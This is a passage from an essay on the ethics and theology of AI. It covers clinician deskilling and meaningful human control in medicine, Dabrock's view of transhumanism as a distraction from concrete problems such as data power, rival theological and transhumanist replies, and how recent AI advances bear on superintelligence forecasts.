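Doctors may also lose the skill they need to disagree with an AI system. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4 percent of the time before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers only compared two periods, so something else may have contributed to the drop. Senior doctors had already told Samhammer and colleagues that younger ones might rely on a system too quickly and gain less experience of their own.

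Doctors' own sense of control is a poor guide to how much control they have. In an older interview study, *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, physicians wanted to keep final responsibility, but their perception of being in control mattered more than their actual control. Doctors could therefore keep the feeling of responsibility that Beck and colleagues want to preserve even after they have lost control.

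It is sometimes sensible to defer to a machine. Samhammer and colleagues describe an experiment in which 14 doctors predicted complications after kidney transplants, first alone and then with an AI system. The system predicted better than the doctors did, but using it did not necessarily improve their predictions. Some of them probably trusted it too little. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control, since a machine can be faster and more accurate. A hospital that insists on independent judgement at every step may harm patients.

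Dabrock and his co-authors offer a partial answer to this, which is to shape the whole process rather than rely on one alert person at the end. They want continuous checks, channels for complaints and a second opinion in doubtful cases. They also ask whether doctors should have to record their own diagnosis before they see the system's, and leave that question to practical tests. This seems the most promising of their ideas, because it would at least show how often a doctor changes her mind and whether she was right to. But it takes time, and it cannot help a doctor who has lost the skill to diagnose on her own.

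Their answer is stronger for choices than for predictions. No system can tell the violinist how much her playing is worth to her, even if it predicts relapses better than any doctor. But a doctor may be unable to notice an error in a prediction. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* warns that clinicians could lose authority yet remain legally and morally responsible for results beyond their control. The proposed liability rules would protect them from some of the financial consequences but would not restore their control.

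The concept of meaningful human control is also unfinished. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), two of whom had written the 2020 text with Dabrock, reviewed the literature in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* and found no robust version of the concept for health care. They warn of a "labelling" gap, which presumably means that a hospital could claim meaningful control without changing anything. The principle in Beck and colleagues' chapter is stricter. If a doctor can neither follow a system nor safely ignore it, the hospital may not hold her responsible for the result. It must then name someone else as responsible or stop using the system for that decision.

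## Why Dabrock treats transhumanism as a distraction

Dabrock would rather see theologians work on questions other than transhumanism, presumably including who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis and who controls a patient's data. In the 2022 essay *Prüft aber alles und das Gute behaltet!*, he writes that there are "simply other pressing problems". This objection concerns the attention transhumanism receives and leaves open whether transhumanists are wrong about ageing, death or superintelligent machines.

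### The argument of the essay

Dabrock makes this argument on pages 639 to 642, and van Oorschot quotes enough of it to show the main steps. On page 640 he discusses comparisons between AI and the doctrine of God. Theologians have long debated God's omniscience and omnipresence, and a system that answers millions of people at once can seem to have similar attributes. Dabrock calls such comparisons *Denksport*, a mental exercise, and thinks they miss the central problem. Studying whether a machine could be omniscient, for example, doesn't explain why a bank's software refuses loans to people from a certain district.

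The ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger also objects to comparing AI with religion, but for a different reason. According to the University of Lucerne's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026), he rejects treating a supposedly omniscient superintelligence as a "techno-religion" because AI offers no personal relationship with the divine. He still measures AI against religion, which Dabrock seems to find unproductive.

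On page 642 Dabrock says that the debates about trans- and posthumanism reach into the "phantasmatic". This is harsher than "speculative", because people are drawn to a phantasm by their wishes and fears. He also thinks these debates have a high potential to distract, which is plausible. A lecture on uploading the mind to a computer will attract more people than one on liability for hospital software, although hospitals already use such software.

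Dabrock considers re-hybridisation (*Rehybridisierung*) "much more dangerous" than fantasies about the singularity. By this he means a renewed mixing of things that modern societies had separated. He fears it could harm a common life that leaves room for religion, and the way people understand self-consciousness and freedom.

Dabrock is therefore comparing two dangers. Someone who thinks the singularity is possible can still accept his argument, provided the other danger is greater or closer. But the argument depends on how likely each danger is, and the passages van Oorschot quotes contain no estimate of either.

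### What is being mixed

Dabrock refers to functional differentiation, the sociological thesis that modern society separates into spheres such as law, science, the economy and religion, each with its own logic. For example, a judge should decide whether an act was legal without considering the defendant's wealth, and a chemist does not need a bishop's approval for a result. The prefix "re-" implies that the spheres were mixed before, as when a medieval bishop was also a landlord and judge.

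Dabrock writes of "this form" of re-hybridisation, but van Oorschot does not quote the preceding sentence, so we can only infer what Dabrock thinks is being mixed.

Dabrock could mean the mixing of religion and technology, since engineers now promise eternal life, as the churches do. The passage on the doctrine of God two pages earlier supports this reading. However, hopes for the singularity would then be a prime example of the mixing, and Dabrock contrasts those hopes with it.

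Dabrock could also be referring to the mixing of people and machines when he writes about re-hybridisation. On the next page he worries that responsibility becomes blurred when machines take part in decisions. He also says that it is dangerous "especially" in a society with separate spheres, which suggests that the mixing may start elsewhere and then damage the spheres.

Dabrock most likely means that digital companies gain power in several spheres at once through the data they hold. Suppose a company runs a messaging service and also lends money. It lowers a woman's credit rating because she belongs to an online prayer group in which many members are in debt. Her religious life now costs her money, even though nobody has forbidden her to pray. If she finds out, she may leave the group or begin to see herself as the rating describes her. This would harm both things Dabrock wants to protect,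 and the company would need only ordinary software to do it.

The spheres were never completely separate. German tax offices collect the church tax, and rich defendants can afford better lawyers. Dabrock has moved between theology, politics and industry for years, and he would hardly call this dangerous, so he would need to say which mixtures do harm. The mixture in the example is harmful because the company uses what it learned in one sphere against the woman in another, and she has no say in it.

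### Dabrock on Silicon Valley

Dabrock returned to the power of AI companies in his 2025 analysis *Fünf nach zwölf* ("Five past twelve"). His Erlangen colleague Max Tretter summarises it in *Von selbstreplizierenden Sonden zu konkreten Anwendungskontexten* (2026), a review of recent theological books on AI. Dabrock describes how Peter Thiel, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and others use their political networks to influence decisions, and their technology and money to sway public opinion in favour of their political allies. He speaks of digital neocolonialism and urges people to defend democratic self-determination even when the situation looks hopeless.

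Dabrock's analysis supports reading re-hybridisation as a mixture of business and politics, though he wrote it three years after the essay. Tretter's summary covers Dabrock's objection to what these men do with their power but does not mention their hopes for longer lives or superintelligence.

Dabrock's known statements mostly criticise the prominence of transhumanism, or the power of people close to it, rather than its content. One partial exception is the word "phantasmatic", which is a judgement on how realistic the ideas are. Another is page 639 of the essay, which van Oorschot cites when she reports the fear that an engineering view of nature will dissolve the "mystery" of the world, although she takes only that one word from Dabrock.

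Dabrock's 2018 argument that human dignity rests on vulnerability would support a further objection, that transhumanism misunderstands what it wants to improve when it regards vulnerability as a defect. As a bioethicist, he may have made this objection elsewhere when discussing enhancement. He does not make it in the quoted parts of the essay, and a transhumanist could fairly complain that he has changed the subject.

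### Theologians looking in the mirror

Van Oorschot's survey supports Dabrock's complaint with evidence from the theological literature. She finds eleven recurring themes:

- The human being as creator of the machine. God gave humans the task of shaping the world, but they are creatures themselves. The biblical scholar Manfred Oeming compares the missionaries of superintelligence to the builders of the Tower of Babel.
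- The human-like machine. Nearly all the theologians say that machines only simulate human abilities, and they defend a difference in kind. Philosophers of technology more often see differences of degree.
- The machine-like human. Critics reject the picture of the brain as a computer, which makes people look like machines and machines look like persons.
- The end of social life, as people lose track of whether they are dealing with a human being.
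- The end of responsible action.
- The end of freedom through surveillance.
- Control of reality by machines, in which the wish to master the whole human constitution ends with humans losing control.
- The end of a view of the world as creation.
- The abolition of death.
- The singularity.
- Transhumanism as a religion or ideology.

The last five belong mainly to the debate about transhumanism. Theologians who write about AI hardly mention the abolition of death, for example, so Dabrock's warning applies more to specialists in transhumanism than to the colleagues most likely to read an essay on AI.

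Van Oorschot was surprised by how little technology she found. The writers use "neural networks", "machine learning" and "self-regulation" side by side and seldom connect them to a particular use, whereas earlier theological debates about technology usually started from its uses. Van Oorschot concludes that many writers see AI as a mirror. When they describe a machine that imitates or surpasses human beings, they mostly express their own view of what a human being is.

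Near the end she brings in Dabrock as a corrective. She quotes his remark about other pressing problems and asks theologians to look at what people do with AI, which would lead them to questions such as data sovereignty. She also wants them to question the habit of imagining AI as an imitation human, since it may create problems that the technology itself does not. For example, a program that sorts X-ray images does not imitate a person, and asking whether it has a soul does not help the radiologist who uses it.

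The mirror metaphor explains well why the debate looks as it does. It does not prove that superintelligence is far off, because people can discuss a real danger for self-absorbed reasons. It also applies to Dabrock, whose fear that separate spheres will merge again reflects a particular picture of a good society that suits a Protestant who values pluralism. Van Oorschot does not want to drop the question of the human being altogether. She says that data sovereignty, too, depends on an idea of what human life in a technical world should be.

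Her survey covers the broad debate, and she notes that theologians who work on particular uses of AI stay much closer to the technology. Dabrock's joint work on hospitals is an example. Tretter finds in his 2026 review that theological ethicists have concentrated on health care and weapons, so at least part of the discipline now does what Dabrock asked for.

### Dürr's answer to a rival faith

The theologian Oliver Dürr does the opposite of what Dabrock recommends. His 2021 book on transhumanism, which van Oorschot quotes at length, treats the movement as a doctrine of salvation directly opposed to Christianity. Dürr says transhumanists see the human being as a kind of biological computer and the world as information, which erases the difference between humans and machines. He also thinks they see a world of separate things in constant competition. Christians, by contrast, believe that things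 exist by sharing in what the triune God gives them and can differ without being rivals.

Turning to death, Dürr contrasts the transhumanist wish for more of the life people already have, if possible without end, with the Christian hope that God will complete a finite life. He calls this completion *Vollendlichkeit*, a word he builds from the German for "completion" and "finitude". Living another thousand years would not reconcile a woman with a brother who died before they made peace. On Dürr's view, she hopes for a different kind of life, which no amount of time can provide.

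Dabrock could reply that Dürr takes the transhumanists' promises too seriously and makes them look more important than they are. But some people believe them. If a man with terminal cancer asks a hospital chaplain whether he should have his body frozen in the hope that doctors will revive him, he deserves more than being told that there are more pressing problems. Dürr would help the chaplain more, though Dabrock would be more useful to a member of parliament drafting a law on health data.

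Dürr's approach also has a weakness, since treating people who want to slow ageing as followers of a rival faith attributes to them beliefs they may not hold. Many of them have no theory of reality as information and just want to stay healthy.

### Sorgner's reply

Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a German philosopher and transhumanist, doubts that enhancement breaks with human nature. In his view, language already upgraded humans. Parents teach a child to speak without asking for the child's consent, and this changes what the child can think and do more thoroughly than most implants would. If that counts as an upgrade, people have never lived in an unimproved state that theologians could defend against technology.

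The reply works against anyone who rejects enhancement merely because it is artificial, but it does not answer Dürr's point about death, since learning to speak carries no promise of salvation. It also ends up supporting Dabrock. If enhancement is as ordinary as teaching a child to talk, the excitement about it is exaggerated, which is roughly what he says.

Sorgner's comparison also leaves out the question of control. Nobody owns the German language, and no company can withdraw it from a speaker who stops paying, but the maker of a brain implant could collect data from it, change its software or go bankrupt. Whether an upgrade makes someone freer depends partly on who controls it, and Dabrock says more about this than Sorgner does in his comparison.

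### Transhumanism outside its niche

Tretter, from Dabrock's own university, raises a different challenge in *Transhumanismus und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), where he says that transhumanism left its niche long ago. He defines it as the conviction that human beings are deficient and ought to overcome their deficiencies by every available means. This definition covers the old dream of uploading the mind, but also healthy people who take the stimulant modafinil to concentrate or inject experimental peptides. His main example from popular culture is a 2026 television series in which the cowboy Lucky Luke loses a duel to a man whose hidden device lets him draw faster.

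Tretter draws on *Gott 2.0* (2024) by Ahmad Milad Karimi to explain AI's role in this. The demand to improve oneself is already in the culture, and therefore in the texts on which developers train their models. The models then repeat it to very many people, though nobody planned this. A tired 70-year-old who asks a chatbot for advice might get a programme for better performance, when she could also have heard that it is normal to slow down.

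This mechanism is plausible, but Tretter supports it with cultural examples and a reading of Karimi, not with tests of chatbots' output. Training data from the same culture will also include many texts about accepting one's limits. Someone would have to compare chatbots' answers to find out which attitude prevails.

Tretter is sceptical about fixing the problem within the technology. Patrick Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, is promoting Gloo, an AI system for churches that has Christian values built in. Tretter objects that Christians disagree about what these values are, as their disputes over abortion and homosexuality show. Choosing one version for everybody would fit poorly with Protestant respect for individual judgement. Since the models learn from the culture, he would rather have people tell different stories, including biblical ones about the worth of imperfect lives. He accepts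 forms of transhumanism that put no new pressure on vulnerable people.

Dabrock and Tretter disagree less than it seems, because they use the word "transhumanism" for different things. Dabrock objects to fantasies about the singularity, while Tretter is mostly concerned with an everyday pressure to perform. That pressure affects how people understand their freedom, so Dabrock could count it among the urgent problems, but he would then have to stop calling transhumanist thinking in general a distraction.

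Political critics go further and consider transhumanism itself dangerous. re:publica's *#rp25 speaker Christopher Coenen* (2025) announces a talk by a political scientist who links transhumanist ideas to Thiel, Elon Musk and JD Vance and argues that they promote the dismantling of democracy. Mühlhoff (2025), in *At re:publica25*, writes that talk of superintelligence and transhumanism is also influencing economic policy in Europe. Both texts are short announcements for conference talks and assert these links without demonstrating them. If the links exist, though, ideas about the singularity help to produce the concentration of power that Dabrock fears, and theologians have good reason to study them.

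### How remote is superintelligence?

When Dabrock wrote of fantasies about the singularity in 2022, he could expect most readers to agree. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 made that wording harder to defend, because Claude outpaced the mathematician guiding it. But the singularity would require AI to improve AI, faster and faster, and a system could be brilliant at mathematics without being able to design its own successor.

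The proof is therefore evidence against the view that demanding intellectual work would stay out of reach of machines, but it doesn't show when superintelligence might arrive. "Phantasmatic" may still suit the hope of uploading a mind, but it is no longer a good word for the idea that machines could surpass people at reasoning.

New results in AI can count against the forecast that superintelligence is remote, but they would not show that Dabrock was wrong about transhumanism in general. The claim that technology cannot save people is a theological judgement about what they need. Dürr's argument for it would stand even if a machine cured every known disease in 2028, because he denies that more life of the present kind amounts to salvation. Equally, someone who expects no superintelligence for a century may still believe that technology will eventually redeem humanity.

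Dabrock's argument about distraction depends more on the forecast than Dürr's does. If machines may soon exceed human abilities, controlling them is a pressing problem, and theologians who discuss it are not ignoring the real world. His fear of re-hybridisation, however, becomes more urgent if such machines arrive soon. A handful of companies would own systems that courts, hospitals, laboratories and governments depended on, and the public would have only a few years to decide what those companies may do with them.
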